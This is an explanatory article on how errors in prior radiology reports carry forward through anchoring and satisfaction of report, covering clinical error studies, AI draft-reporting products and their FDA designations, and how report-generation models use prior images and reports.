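# Anchoring to prior reports in AI-assisted radiology, and how errors carry forward

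## How a follow-up scan is reported, and where an earlier error can enter

A radiologist is a doctor who diagnoses disease from images of the inside of the body, such as X-ray pictures (radiographs) and computed tomography (CT) scans, which build cross-sections from many X-ray measurements. The radiologist writes a report of the conclusions for the doctor who ordered the scan. Many patients return for further scans, and the radiologist who reads the new one usually has the prior study, which includes the earlier images and the signed report on them (the prior report). The prior report helps the radiologist judge what has changed, but if it is wrong, the radiologist may repeat the mistake, which is called a carried-forward error. Some of the AI models that now draft reports also take the prior report as input, so both the model and the radiologist may use it.

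### A dental crown on three radiographs

Haddad, Salame and Tack (2023), in *An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography*, describe a 79-year-old man on dialysis who had a persistent cough and recurrent pneumonias over several months. His chest radiograph showed clouded and partly collapsed lung at both bases, worse on the right, along with a dialysis catheter and an electronic device over the heart. It also showed a round, dense object at the right main bronchus, the airway into the right lung. The radiologist did not mention the object in the report. The treating clinician noticed it, and the radiologist then reviewed the older films and found it on those taken one and two months earlier. CT showed that the object was inside the bronchus. Doctors passed an instrument into the airway and removed a metal dental crown, which the patient had probably inhaled.

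The authors treat the three readings as the same error made three times. They attribute the first to a simple lapse of judgment. They suspect that earlier reports influenced the second and third, because a radiologist who relies on a prior report is more likely to repeat its errors. This remains a suspicion, because the article doesn't quote any of the three reports or include the radiologists' accounts of what they had read before dictating. Radiologists who never opened the earlier reports could have dismissed the same object for the same bad reason. The case does show that an omission can carry forward from one report to the next, since there was no sentence about the crown for anyone to copy.

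Radiologists distinguish perceptual errors, in which the reader does not notice an abnormality that is visible in retrospect, from interpretive or cognitive errors, in which the reader notices it but misjudges it. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, puts perceptual errors at 60–80% of the total and cognitive errors at 20–40%. Haddad and colleagues class the crown as an interpretive error, reasoning that the radiologists probably saw such an obvious object and thought it irrelevant. That inference is shaky because things that readers overlook often look obvious afterwards. Onder, Yarasir and colleagues (2021), in *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples*, describe an experiment in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules missed a picture of a gorilla inserted into the chest CT. The distinction matters in practice because software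 that marks a suspicious spot may help a reader who never noticed the crown, but it does much less for one who noticed it and dismissed it.

### From referral to signature

The American College of Radiology, in its *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, wants the request for an examination to include the pertinent signs and symptoms and calls a specific question helpful. For a follow-up scan, the referring doctor may have read the last report and may pass on its diagnosis as part of the patient's history. A radiologist who doesn't open the prior report can therefore still read its conclusion in the request. The radiologist sometimes adds to the history from the patient's chart, according to RadiologyInfo.org's *All About Your Radiology Report*, a patient guide sponsored by the College and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Chart notes may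 also contain copied errors. One doctor quoted in *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives on the usability of the hospital electronic medical record* complained that staff cut and paste, "which means often wrong information is perpetuated", though this was an opinion about clinical notes in general and included no rate for imaging reports.

Next the radiologist opens the new images alongside older ones. The choice of older study also determines which prior report the radiologist is likely to consult. Picture archives can choose the older study automatically, mostly by body region. *Natural Language Processing and Graph Theory*, an article on how to represent a patient's imaging record, criticizes matching by body region because a CT of the neck or shoulder may also show the top of a lung, yet never be offered as a comparison for a chest scan.

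An earlier error can enter a follow-up report most directly through the prior report. Radiologists cannot ignore it, because the College makes comparison with relevant earlier examinations and reports part of the consultation, when available and appropriate. Onder and colleagues list failure to compare as a separate type of error, and in the same entry they warn against trusting the earlier report too much.

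The findings section is written next and covers the body region by region. Old text can enter here as a copied or paraphrased description, or through a single word such as "unchanged," which describes interval change, the difference between two examinations. If a radiologist writes that a "benign cyst" is unchanged after comparing only its size, they have repeated the old diagnosis without testing it. Readers can also draw conclusions from what a report leaves out. RadiologyInfo.org tells patients that when a report does not discuss an area the scan covered, the radiologist usually looked and found no problem there. A doctor who read the three reports on the man with the crown would have had reason to think his right bronchus was clear.

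The impression comes last in the body of the report and gives the main conclusions, with possible causes and advice on further tests. Referring doctors need this part most for their decisions. When the radiologist or a program condenses the findings, an inherited error in them can pass into the impression. The referring doctor may then include the impression in the next request, which sends the error back to radiology.

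An unsigned report can be a draft or a preliminary report. In the College's usage, a draft is available only to a radiologist, while a preliminary report may go to the treating doctors when they need an immediate answer. A radiologist who spots an inherited error in a draft can delete it before anyone acts on it. A preliminary report may already have guided treatment, so the College wants practices to archive it and to tell the treating doctor of any significant difference from the final version. The final report is the definitive record. The radiologist should proofread it before signing, and the practice must keep it retrievable for future reference, since it will be the prior report at the next scan.

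### Three biases with different sources

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first judgment one meets or forms, and adjusting too little when the evidence points elsewhere. Onder and colleagues describe a radiologist who anchored to his own first reading, with no earlier report involved. A 10-year-old girl arrived after a road accident with signs of severe head injury, and emergency staff put a breathing tube into her airway. They then noticed that her left lung was not filling with air, and the radiologist on call read the CT as a torn bronchus. A clinician telephoned to say that the tube had been hard to place, and asked whether a blocked airway could explain the collapsed lung. The radiologist rejected the idea. He then read that a torn bronchus usually comes with other severe chest injuries and with air around the heart and windpipe. The girl had neither, so he looked for exceptional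 cases that fitted his diagnosis. By the second day after admission, the lung was filling almost normally and a tear had become unlikely.

In satisfaction of report, the radiologist relies on the judgment of whoever wrote the prior report. Onder and colleagues summarize this thinking as "They cannot be wrong" and give the example of a man who had repeated neck CTs after cancer of the larynx. The scans included the tops of both lungs, and each report noted the same scarring there. A nodule was growing within the scar on the right. Relying on the earlier reports, the radiologists did not examine the area carefully and repeatedly missed the nodule until it was large. A biopsy showed a new cancer that had started in the lung. Onder and colleagues attribute the misses largely to a failure to look, whereas Haddad and colleagues believe that their radiologists saw the crown and dismissed it. Satisfaction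 of report can thus cause both perceptual and interpretive errors, as the classification in Onder and colleagues allows. It made up 6% of the errors in one large series that Brady cites.

Sources use different names for these errors. Radiopaedia, an online reference work for radiologists, and Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues (2024), in *Let us talk about mistakes*, use "alliterative bias" as another name for "satisfaction of report". RSNA's *Cognitive Biases in Diagnostic Radiology* uses "alliterative bias" for the pull of an earlier diagnosis that merely sounds similar to the correct one, and "diagnostic momentum" for the uncritical adoption of a diagnosis from a prior report or referral. Anyone who searches incident records or the literature for these errors needs all three terms.

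Automation bias means following a machine's suggestion when one's own reading of the evidence would have been better. For example, a radiologist might correctly read a faint line across a rib as a fracture, then leave it out of her report because the software did not mark it.

These biases can also act together. Suppose a prior report wrongly calls a nodule a scar, and an AI model given that report drafts "stable scar". The radiologist may take the draft as confirmation of the prior report. But if the model copied the label from that report, their agreement is no evidence that the label is correct. Treating it as confirmation would be automation bias towards the draft and, indirectly, satisfaction of report.

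### What an AI draft is, and which products exist

An AI draft report is text in the form of a radiology report, written by a model for a radiologist to edit and sign. Older kinds of imaging software do something narrower. For example, the chest X-ray product in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in September 2026, detects suspected abnormalities and shows where they are. Each mark is a claim about one place, so the radiologist can look there and accept or reject it. A draft can contain many claims, including that organs are normal and that old findings have not changed, and some of these can't be checked by looking at a single spot. The radiologist also has to notice what the draft leaves out.

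Draft reports appeal to radiologists because they no longer have to start from a blank page. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz observes that detection tools, by contrast, can slow the work down because someone has to check whether every mark is correct.

Several writing tools on the market in December 2026 differ in how much of the reporting work they do. Rad AI's Impressions, which the same article covers, turns the radiologist's dictated findings into an impression in that doctor's own style. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes HOPPR Presto, which collects findings from other AI models that the practice has chosen and puts them into each radiologist's template as a draft. Imaging Technology News' *DeepHealth Launches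 Reporting Pro to Automate Radiology Report Writing* (2026) describes Reporting Pro, which combines dictation, AI findings, measurements and AI-written impressions. All three work at least partly from findings that a radiologist or another program supplies, so a wrong finding can appear in the draft as a well-formed sentence.

Models that draft reports from the images are at an earlier regulatory stage. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had granted breakthrough device designation to First Read, which drafts text for chest radiographs. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, writes that the planned reports would cover more than 100 findings, but according to Aidoc's footnote, the designation covers four life-threatening ones. The company describes First Read as investigational, neither cleared nor approved, and lists automation bias among the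 known risks of such tools. Cognita CXR, from a subsidiary of the American practice group Radiology Partners, generates preliminary chest X-ray findings for radiologists to finalize. It also has a breakthrough designation, according to AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*.

Harrison.ai's designation, from late November 2026, is the most relevant to carried-forward errors. According to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology Reporting* (2026), the software analyzes the current image together with relevant prior images, the patient's clinical history and prior reports. Research models had already combined earlier images and reports, including the one in *Utilizing Longitudinal Chest X-Rays and Reports to Pre-Fill Radiology Reports*.

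All news of this designation traces back to the company. According to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*, before the agency authorizes a device for sale, it generally cannot disclose whether a company has requested or received a designation unless the company has made that public. The FDA does list designated devices that it has since authorized. That list includes Harrison.ai's Annalise Enterprise and a CT triage tool from Aidoc, and a buyer who sees the company names there could easily mistake those entries for the drafting software.

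A designation gives the manufacturer more contact with FDA staff during development and priority in the review of later submissions, but the device must still meet the agency's standards for safety and effectiveness before the company may market it. By June 30, 2026, the FDA had granted 1,320 designations and authorized 210 of the devices, about 16%. Some of the rest are recent and may still be authorized, so these figures don't give a failure rate. Harrison.ai states in the same announcement that its drafting device is for investigational use only and that the FDA has neither cleared nor approved it.

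The company also reports that, in a pilot study, showing radiologists the draft cut reporting time by 49% (95% confidence interval 43% to 54%). In its internal test on 14 kinds of urgent or important finding, the draft contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working without it had missed. This gives the radiologist a chance to catch them, which is a real benefit if the figure holds up elsewhere. Neither figure measures how often a model that reads prior reports repeats their errors in the draft, or how often the radiologist then signs a report containing such an error, which a buyer would also want to know.

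## Reading with a prior report: how often its errors are repeated

The dental crown case raised only a suspicion that the earlier reports had shaped the later ones. Larger collections of such cases can show how often radiologists miss the same finding twice. The reason is harder to establish, and few researchers have designed a study to find it.

### 656 delayed diagnoses at an Army medical center

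Kim and Mansfield (2014), in *Fool me twice*, reviewed 656 examinations on which radiologists at a US Army medical center had missed or misjudged something that was discovered later. The cases date from July 2002 to January 2010 and were not collected systematically. A case was added whenever someone became aware of it, according to *Research and Classification of Errors*, Medality's video lecture for radiologists. The department discussed the cases at its problem case conferences. According to Brady, faculty radiologists had made all of the errors, so trainees' inexperience can't explain them.

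Two radiologists went through the file and agreed on the causes of each delay, choosing from a list of twelve. They could name several causes for one case, and in 67% of cases they did. Sorantin and colleagues give the share of cases to which each cause applied:

| Type of error | What goes wrong | Share of the 656 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reading | The radiologist does not report a visible abnormality | 82% |
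| Satisfaction of search | The radiologist finds one abnormality and overlooks another | 44% |
| Faulty reasoning | The radiologist sees that something is abnormal but names the wrong cause | 17% |
| Location | The abnormality lies at the edge of the images or outside the area of interest | 14% |
| Satisfaction of report | The radiologist relies too much on the report of an earlier examination | 12% |
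| Prior examination | The radiologist does not consult earlier images or reports | 11% |
| Lack of knowledge | The radiologist sees the finding but does not know enough to interpret it | 6% |
| Technique | The limits of the examination hide the finding | 4% |
| History | The radiologist has a wrong or incomplete clinical history | 3% |
| Complacency | The radiologist over-reads a finding, giving it more weight than it deserves | 2% |
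| Complication | A radiological procedure harms the patient | 1% |
| Poor communication | A correct report does not get through to the treating doctor | about 0% |

Satisfaction of report ranks fifth, at 12% of cases (about 79 of the 656). Brady's 6% is its share of all errors. Most cases involved more than one error, so the two percentages describe the same group.

Secondary accounts disagree on the total number of errors. Brady gives 1,269, as do Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues (2024) in *Errors in Radiology*. AuntMinnie gives 1,279 in its preview of the authors' conference talk, as does the Medality lecture, which describes the published paper. One figure is probably a typing error, and a difference of ten is too small to change the 6%. Sorantin and colleagues make a more important mistake, putting radiography's share of the errors at 82%, where the other accounts have 54%. The figure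 for under-reading is also 82%, so they probably copied it into the wrong list.

In 196 of the 656 cases (30%), radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a later examination. The AuntMinnie preview breaks down both the original and the repeated misses by imaging technique, including magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and nuclear medicine.

| Technique | First miss (656 cases) | Later miss (196 cases) |
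|---|---|---|
| Radiography | 354 (54%) | 118 (60%) |
| CT | 200 (31%) | 46 (23%) |
| MRI | 75 (11%) | 17 (9%) |
| Nuclear medicine | 18 (3%) | 13 (7%) |
| Ultrasound | 9 (1%) | 2 (1%) |

The two columns count different examinations, so dividing 118 by 354 does not give the share of radiograph misses that radiologists repeat. A patient whose tumor went unreported on a radiograph may have had a CT next, and a second miss on that CT would be counted in the CT row. Radiographs make up a somewhat larger share of the later misses than of the first ones, possibly because tumors and fractures are harder to see on them, or because patients have more follow-up radiographs than follow-up CTs.

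The true rate of repetition may be higher than 30%, because the file could not include errors that nobody discovered, and several later readers must have missed some of those. But it may also be lower, because colleagues may have been keener to file cases with two or three misses, which make better conference stories than cases with one. Nobody can say which effect is larger. The longest delay in the collection is also unclear, since the Medality lecturer gives it once as eight years and once as twelve.

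The reviewers attributed about 79 cases to satisfaction of report, or reliance on an earlier report. Even if all 79 were among the 196 repeated misses, they would account for only about 40% of them. In their conference material, Kim and Mansfield attributed the repetition to under-reading, satisfaction of search, faulty reasoning and location, and did not list satisfaction of report as a cause.

The count of 79 is uncertain. A reviewer who opens the file years later sees two matching reports and a diagnosis that contradicts both, but has to guess what the radiologist would have concluded without the prior report.

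### Why a second miss does not prove influence

Suppose a small, pale tumor lies behind a rib. One radiologist misses it in March, and another misses it in September without having opened the March report. The two reports look like a carried-forward error, but each radiologist missed the tumor independently because it was hard to see.

Second readers repeat earlier misses more often than one might expect, because radiologists catch most of the easy abnormalities on the first examination and those that remain are, on average, harder to detect. The second reader will therefore miss a larger share of them than of abnormalities in general, even without seeing the first report. Since difficulty alone should produce a high rate of repeated misses, the question is whether seeing the first report raises that rate further.

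Research on old mammograms (breast radiographs) gives an idea of how far the difficulty of seeing a cancer can explain repeated errors. Brady summarizes a 1993 study by Harvey and colleagues, in which radiologists reread the earlier mammograms of women whose breast cancer had since been found. They identified signs of cancer in 41% of cases when they did not know the outcome and in 75% when they did. In roughly a third of these women, then, the cancer was in practice visible only to someone who knew about it. Several radiologists could miss such a cancer year after year without being influenced by each other's reports.

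Two readers can also share a reason for missing a finding that is not especially faint. One of Kim and Mansfield's cases, which the Medality lecturer shows, is a CT requested to rule out a kidney stone in a patient with flank pain. The radiologist correctly reported no stones but missed a subtle mass in the muscle beside the spine. An MRI a month later showed the mass to be much larger, and it was a rare cancer. Any radiologist given the same request would have looked at the kidneys first and might have missed the mass for the same reason.

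A repeated miss of an obvious object does not prove influence either. In a counterexample from the lecture, a skilled pediatric radiologist twice failed to report a swallowed coin, although it was easy to see and the request said that the child had swallowed one. The radiologist could not explain the misses afterwards.

A repeated wrong detail is better evidence of copying than a repeated omission. Two radiologists working independently may well both overlook a nodule, but they are unlikely to make the same measurement error or place the same lesion on the wrong side. When such an error reappears, the second radiologist probably copied it. Even then, the earlier report may not have influenced the diagnosis, because the second radiologist may have looked at the images, reached the same wrong diagnosis unaided and copied the sentence to save time.

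### Consultants who check a trainee's report

In many hospitals, a trainee drafts the report and a consultant (a fully qualified senior doctor) checks it. Like a prior report, the draft shows the consultant a colleague's judgment before they sign, though it describes the same scan rather than an earlier one. In *Trainee radiologist reports as a source of confirmation bias in radiology*, Nanapragasam, Bhatnagar and Birchall (2018) studied a specialist brain and spine imaging service. They compared the 100 most recent cases considered by a discrepancy forum (a meeting where radiologists review errors) with the service's whole output.

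Trainees drafted 18% of all reports but 52% of the erroneous ones. Consultants working alone wrote the rest. A report drafted by a trainee was about five times as likely to appear among the forum's errors as one a consultant wrote alone. With only 100 cases, the 52% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, but even the low end is far above 18%.

The likely cause, according to the paper, is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for what supports a view one already has. On this account, the consultant reads the trainee's conclusion, looks for the findings in it and misses others.

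Night and weekend work could explain some of the errors in trainee-first reports, but not all of them. Scans from outside normal hours made up 18% of the service's work and 36% of its erroneous reports, and trainees often cover those hours. Trainee-first reports also made up 18% of the work, but they accounted for 52% of the errors. Even if trainees had reported every out-of-hours scan first, those scans would account for only 36 of the 100 errors, so at least 16 must have come from trainee-first reports on scans done in normal hours. Radiology Business's account of the study treats after-hours imaging and trainee reporting as the same thing, which these figures rule out.

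Case mix is harder to dismiss. If trainees report mostly emergency patients, or if supervisors give them complicated scans to learn from, their reports would contain more errors whoever checked them. How cases reach the forum may also matter. A disagreement over a trainee's report is useful teaching material, and colleagues may feel freer to submit it than a consultant's solo mistake. Neither explanation requires bias in the checking.

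A consultant given a finished draft may also spend less time on the images, and would then miss more regardless of what the draft said. Comparing shares of reports can't distinguish this haste from anchoring. The distinction matters because more time would address haste, while hiding the draft at first might address anchoring. In the passages that Radiology Business quotes, the authors suggest that awareness of the bias may be enough to reduce errors somewhat without slowing reporting. They did not test this, and it seems optimistic.

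### Bone lesions with a biopsy to settle the answer

A weakness of all error collections is that radiologists decide what counts as an error. Lange, Petersen and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of Prior Imaging Information on Diagnostic Accuracy for Focal Skeletal Processes*, avoided this by checking imaging reports against biopsy results. They studied 216 consecutive bone biopsies from 207 patients in Denmark, all of whom had had at least two kinds of imaging (radiography, CT or MRI) in the six months before the biopsy. Pathologists had found cancer in 132 samples and none in the other 84. Two reviewers classified the conclusion of each imaging report as malignant, benign or inconclusive, and the researchers checked whether reports were more accurate when another kind of scan had come first.

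None of the differences in accuracy between readings with and without earlier imaging was statistically significant. For CT, accuracy was 79.3% without an earlier MRI and 69.0% with one. For MRI, it was 83.1% without an earlier radiograph and 92.8% with one. According to the paper, some of the groups were too small to reveal a real difference, so this is weak evidence that earlier imaging has no effect. The paper also raises the possibility that two effects could cancel out, with a correct first scan helping the next reader and an incorrect one misleading them.

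CT specificity, the share of benign lesions that readers correctly called benign, stood out. It was 93.6% when no MRI had come first and 44.4% when one had. Whenever the first MRI report had called a benign lesion malignant or missed a cancer, the report on the following CT repeated the error. Lange and colleagues suggest that radiologists defer to the technique they consider more accurate. In support, they note that radiologists usually caught cancers that had been missed on a radiograph, missing only 7% of them on a subsequent MRI and 30% on a subsequent CT.

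This pattern would be expected if radiologists anchored to a trusted earlier result, but it rests on very few patients. Only 29 CTs followed an MRI, and the published percentages imply that nine of those concerned benign lesions. Radiologists got four of the nine right (95% confidence interval 13.7% to 78.8%).

The way patients entered the study could also produce this pattern. Doctors order a biopsy when they suspect cancer. If an MRI and a CT both suggest that a benign lesion is malignant, the patient will very probably have a biopsy and so appear in the data. If the CT corrects the MRI, the doctor may cancel the biopsy, and the corrected error is then left out of the data. A benign lesion that resembles cancer on one kind of scan may also resemble it on another. The seven cancers that went unrecognized first on CT and then on a radiograph are even weaker evidence of anchoring, because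 radiologists recognized only 31% of all the cancers on radiographs.

### What radiologists gain from earlier studies

Radiologists still need the old images, because only an earlier study can show interval change, which often decides the diagnosis. A nodule that has stayed the same size for years is much less worrying than one that was absent last spring. Doshi and colleagues, whose work AuntMinnie covers, point out that each earlier examination is another chance to show that a finding of uncertain meaning is stable or harmless, which can spare the patient a further scan. Pesapane and colleagues write that comparison with previous mammograms markedly improves radiologists' performance and can reduce unnecessary referrals, and that satisfaction of report is no reason to give it up.

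In Kim and Mansfield's data, failure to consult earlier studies contributed to 11% of the delayed diagnoses, almost as many as the 12% in which the reviewers saw too much reliance on an earlier report. Radiologists usually look at earlier studies when they have them, so the 11% probably comes from a minority of readings. If so, skipping the comparison is considerably more dangerous per reading than making it. Skipping it is also legally risky for the radiologist. Radiology Today describes a malpractice case in which the plaintiff's expert called a failure to compare two sets of chest radiographs a "clear breach" of the standard of care.

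*Influence of Prior Radiologic Information on the Interpretation of Radiographic Examinations* (Aideyan, Berbaum and Smith, 1995) provides the most detailed evidence on what old images and old reports each contribute. In the study, 35 radiologists interpreted 311 radiography cases during clinical work. Each radiologist first read the current radiograph with only the information on the request, and recorded a diagnosis and a confidence level. The radiologist then received either the previous radiographs or the previous written reports, chosen at random, and revised the reading if necessary. Finally, the radiologist received the other set and did a third reading.

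Both the reports and the old radiographs made the radiologists more confident, but the radiographs had the larger effect. When the reports came first, the radiologists made new observations in 17.3% of cases after reading them, and in 19.9% after also seeing the old radiographs. When the radiographs came first, they led to new observations in 16.9% of cases, and the reports then led to new ones in only 7.3%. The radiologists changed 14% of diagnoses after seeing the reports first and 9% after then seeing the radiographs. In the opposite order, they changed 11% after the radiographs and a further 5% after the reports. Most changes made the diagnosis more specific.

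A radiologist who has already studied the old images therefore seems to gain relatively little from the old report. This is relevant to deciding when to show the report, because the old images provide much of the benefit without revealing a colleague's conclusion.

Aideyan and colleagues measured confidence, observations and changes, but not accuracy. A more specific diagnosis can still be wrong, and a radiologist who adopts an error from an old report will also feel more confident. Every radiologist in the study had committed to a reading of the current image before seeing anything older, so the results can't show what happens when someone opens the old report first, as many radiologists do in practice.

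### The experiment that would separate difficulty from influence

Controlled experiments that vary the prior report are rare. Lange and colleagues searched for studies of whether access to earlier examinations helps and found four. All four compared radiographs with older radiographs and relied on questionnaires that asked the radiologists whether the older material had been valuable. Such questionnaires are a poor way to detect anchoring, because people are bad at noticing it in themselves. Lange and colleagues also cite earlier work on radiographs as showing that a reader who sees a negative report before the images is more likely to miss a significant abnormality, but they don't give the size of the effect. Aideyan and colleagues randomized the order in which radiologists saw the old material, but used genuine reports with no planted errors.

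Two experiments on expectation come close to measuring how often readers repeat a prior report's errors, with conflicting results. In one, described in Diagnostic Imaging, twelve board-certified radiologists looked for lung lesions in 20 normal and 20 abnormal chest images. Two weeks later they unknowingly read the same images again, this time with a note that began by stating that the images had been reported as normal. The researchers concluded that prior knowledge affects interpretation. But the experiment studied knowledge of outcomes, including its effect on expert witnesses, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a colleague's earlier report. In the other, also described in Diagnostic Imaging, expectations did not affect how experts read chest radiographs with simulated lesions. Rubin, a commentator there, doubted how far this would generalize, since nobody had said how large or obvious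 the lesions were.

A study could settle the matter by showing the same images to radiologists under different conditions. One group would read a follow-up scan with the old images but no prior report. A second group would also get a correct prior report, and a third would get a report with a realistic error, such as a missed nodule or a tumor described as a scar. Biopsy or long follow-up would establish the right answer. Because every group reads the same images, the error rate without a report would measure how hard the cases are, and any additional errors in the third group would measure the false report's influence. The group with the correct report would show what radiologists lose when they read without one.

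The false reports would have to be rare among the cases, because radiologists who notice several will stop trusting any of them and read differently than they do at work. The researchers would also need some healthy patients whose prior reports describe a disease they don't have, since readers can repeat false alarms as well as misses. The readings would have to take place outside patient care, so that nobody would be treated on the basis of an invented report.

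Testing for satisfaction of report would not be technically difficult. Brady's review includes a 1997 study by Tudor and colleagues that had nearly the right design. Five experienced radiologists read a set of radiographs with known answers, first without clinical information and then, five months later, with it. Their mean accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. The same design would test satisfaction of report if the radiologists received a prior report instead of the clinical information, and if that report was wrong in some cases.

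As a cheaper first step, a hospital could mix follow-up scans on which its own radiologists had repeated an earlier miss with ordinary scans, and give them all to readers who had not seen them, half with the original prior report and half without. If both groups missed the previously missed lesions equally often, the hospital would do better to work on detection than on how it displays old reports.

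## Choosing what a report-writing model is given from earlier studies

Professional standards for radiologists include consulting the prior report, but a report-writing model receives only what its developers supply. Developers can give it the prior images, the prior report, both or neither, and each choice leads to different errors in the drafts.

### How the model writes a report

Most of these systems are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes MAIRA-X, a model for chest radiographs from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. First, a neural network called an image encoder divides an image of 518 by 518 pixels into 1,369 small squares and produces a list of numbers for each one. A smaller network then converts these lists into the form a language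 model uses to represent words.

The converted images and some text make up the prompt. The text can include instructions, the reason for the examination and the prior report. From this prompt a language model, the decoder, writes the new report one word at a time. (Strictly speaking, it writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) At each step it calculates how probable every possible next word is, given the prompt and the words it has already written. It adds a probable word and repeats the calculation until the report is complete. The probability of a whole report is the product of the probabilities of its words:

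P(R | X) = P(w₁ | X) × P(w₂ | w₁, X) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, X)

Here R is the report, n is its word count, w₁ is the first word and wₙ the last, and X is everything in the prompt. The vertical bar means "given".

The old report and the new image affect this calculation in the same way, by making some words more probable than others. The formula does not distinguish the image, which is evidence, from the old report, which is a radiologist's opinion of an older image. A model can learn that difference only in training.

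Developers train the model on examinations that radiologists have already reported. Training adjusts the model to make the words the radiologist wrote more probable, which reduces a quantity called the loss, the negative logarithm of P(R | X). According to *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), most models that use earlier studies are built on this loss. It rewards agreement with the signed report, whether or not that report was right.

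### Leaving the earlier study out

A model that receives only the current images is the simplest to build and run, and it can't copy from a prior report, although an old diagnosis can still reach it through the stated reason for the examination. But it can't judge interval change, so the radiologist must add every comparison.

Radiologists often compare a new study with earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues searched 2,461 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest radiographs and reports from a Boston hospital, for the words "prior", "previous", "recent" and "earlier". They found at least one of these words in 47.3% of the reports, not counting phrases such as "no prior". The share of reports with a comparison is probably higher, since the search did not include "unchanged" or "stable".

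If developers train a model on reports that mention earlier studies but withhold those studies, it learns to write comparisons without any basis for them. Suppose a radiologist wrote that an effusion (fluid around the lung) "has increased". The current image shows the effusion but not its size last week, so the model can't learn when "increased" is correct, only how often radiologists use the word when describing effusions. It will then use the word for new patients, including some who have never had a scan before. This is a hallucinated comparison, a statement about change since a study that the model never received.

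Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* that invented comparisons with earlier exams can also displace useful information. If a draft describes the size of the heart as unchanged, the doctor doesn't learn whether the heart is enlarged. A model without access to prior reports can't copy errors from them, but it can introduce a new one, because if a radiologist signs the draft, the invented comparison will be in the prior report at the next scan.

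Banerjee and colleagues tried to train a model that received no earlier images or reports to stop inventing references to them. Before this training, the model's reports on 1,383 test studies contained an average of 1.34 lines referring to earlier examinations, and 52% of the reports had at least one such line. The researchers had GPT-4 remove these references from 19,806 real reports, so that "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". They then used direct preference optimization, which trained the model to make each edited report more probable relative to the original. They tried three versions, which gave different weights to lines that were the same in both reports. These versions reduced the average to between 0.28 and 0.42 lines per report, and the share of reports with at least one such line to between 21% and 27%.

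Ordinary further training on the edited reports hardly helped, and the model still wrote 1.28 lines per report that referred to earlier studies. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone cannot solve the problem. But GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references, and by the paper's estimate, 23,169 lines with references remained in the 19,806 edited reports. That is 1.17 per report, close to the model's own rate, so the model may simply have reproduced its training data. The experiment does not show what properly cleaned reports would achieve.

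Strong suppression may also have made the drafts less accurate. For 33 studies, a radiologist or a trainee compared each model's draft with the original report, without knowing which model had written it. They found major errors in 64% of the original model's drafts and in 85% of those from the version with the fewest invented comparisons, a difference of seven drafts. The standard version of the method nearly halved the invented comparisons in this sample, and 64% of its drafts had major errors, the same as the original model. These high error rates come from a 2024 research model. A more lasting limitation is that even if the method removed every invented comparison, the drafts would contain no comparisons at all, and radiologists would still have to write them.

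### Supplying old images, old reports or both

A model given the old images can compare the two examinations without receiving the previous radiologist's conclusion. *CPVB-RG* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, which subtracts the numbers representing the old image from those representing the new one, so that changes stand out against unchanged anatomy. The model also receives clinical text such as the patient's history, which may mention an old diagnosis.

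Images take up more of the prompt than reports do. In MAIRA-X, each image adds 1,369 tokens, while every report in the dataset takes up fewer than 800. Comparing images can also lead to errors, because a structure appears in a different place if the patient stands a little differently, and the model may treat that shift as a change in the disease. According to Zhou and colleagues, many methods don't correct for this.

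When a patient has no earlier examination, some models, including CPVB-RG, use a second copy of the current image in its place. Because the two images match, a model may describe findings as unchanged even though there is nothing to compare them with. Libra, another model that compares images, has a component that helps it recognize the duplicate.

The prior report is easier to supply than the prior images, and it names findings that the model would otherwise have to detect. *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Nicolson, Dowling and colleagues, 2023) adapts an existing model to take the prior report as a prompt. When there is no prior report, the prompt contains special markers for "no previous findings" and "no previous impression", which are less ambiguous than a duplicate image used in place of a missing one. But a model that receives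 the old report without the old images can't check one against the other, so if the report calls a tumor a scar, the model can only detect the error from the new image.

Nicolson and colleagues also prompted the model with its own draft from the previous examination when no radiologist's report was available. Zhou and colleagues consider this a promising direction. It looks like the riskiest arrangement for carrying errors forward, because the model can be given its own mistake as input without any radiologist having reviewed it.

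A model given both the old images and the old report could in principle check one against the other. *Utilizing Longitudinal Chest X-Rays and Reports to Pre-Fill Radiology Reports* compares the four options on 2,058 examinations from MIMIC-CXR. A program looked for 14 kinds of finding in each draft and in the radiologist's report. In the table, precision is the share of the drafts' findings that the radiologists also reported, and recall is the share of the radiologists' findings that the drafts included. F1 combines the two into a score from 0 to 1.

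| Earlier material supplied | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.320 | 0.390 |
| Prior image | 0.522 | 0.340 | 0.412 |
| Prior report | 0.539 | 0.411 | 0.466 |
| Prior image and report | 0.538 | 0.434 | 0.480 |

The models given earlier material also had a modified decoder, which may explain part of their lead over the model given none. Comparing old images with old reports is more informative: adding the old report to a model that already had the old image raised F1 by 0.068, while adding the old image to one that already had the old report raised it by only 0.014. The radiologists in Aideyan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, gained more from the old radiographs than from the old reports. The paper suggests that old reports help the model because it can transfer text directly from them to the new report. If so, some of the measured benefit comes from copying,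 which helps only if the old report was right and still applies.

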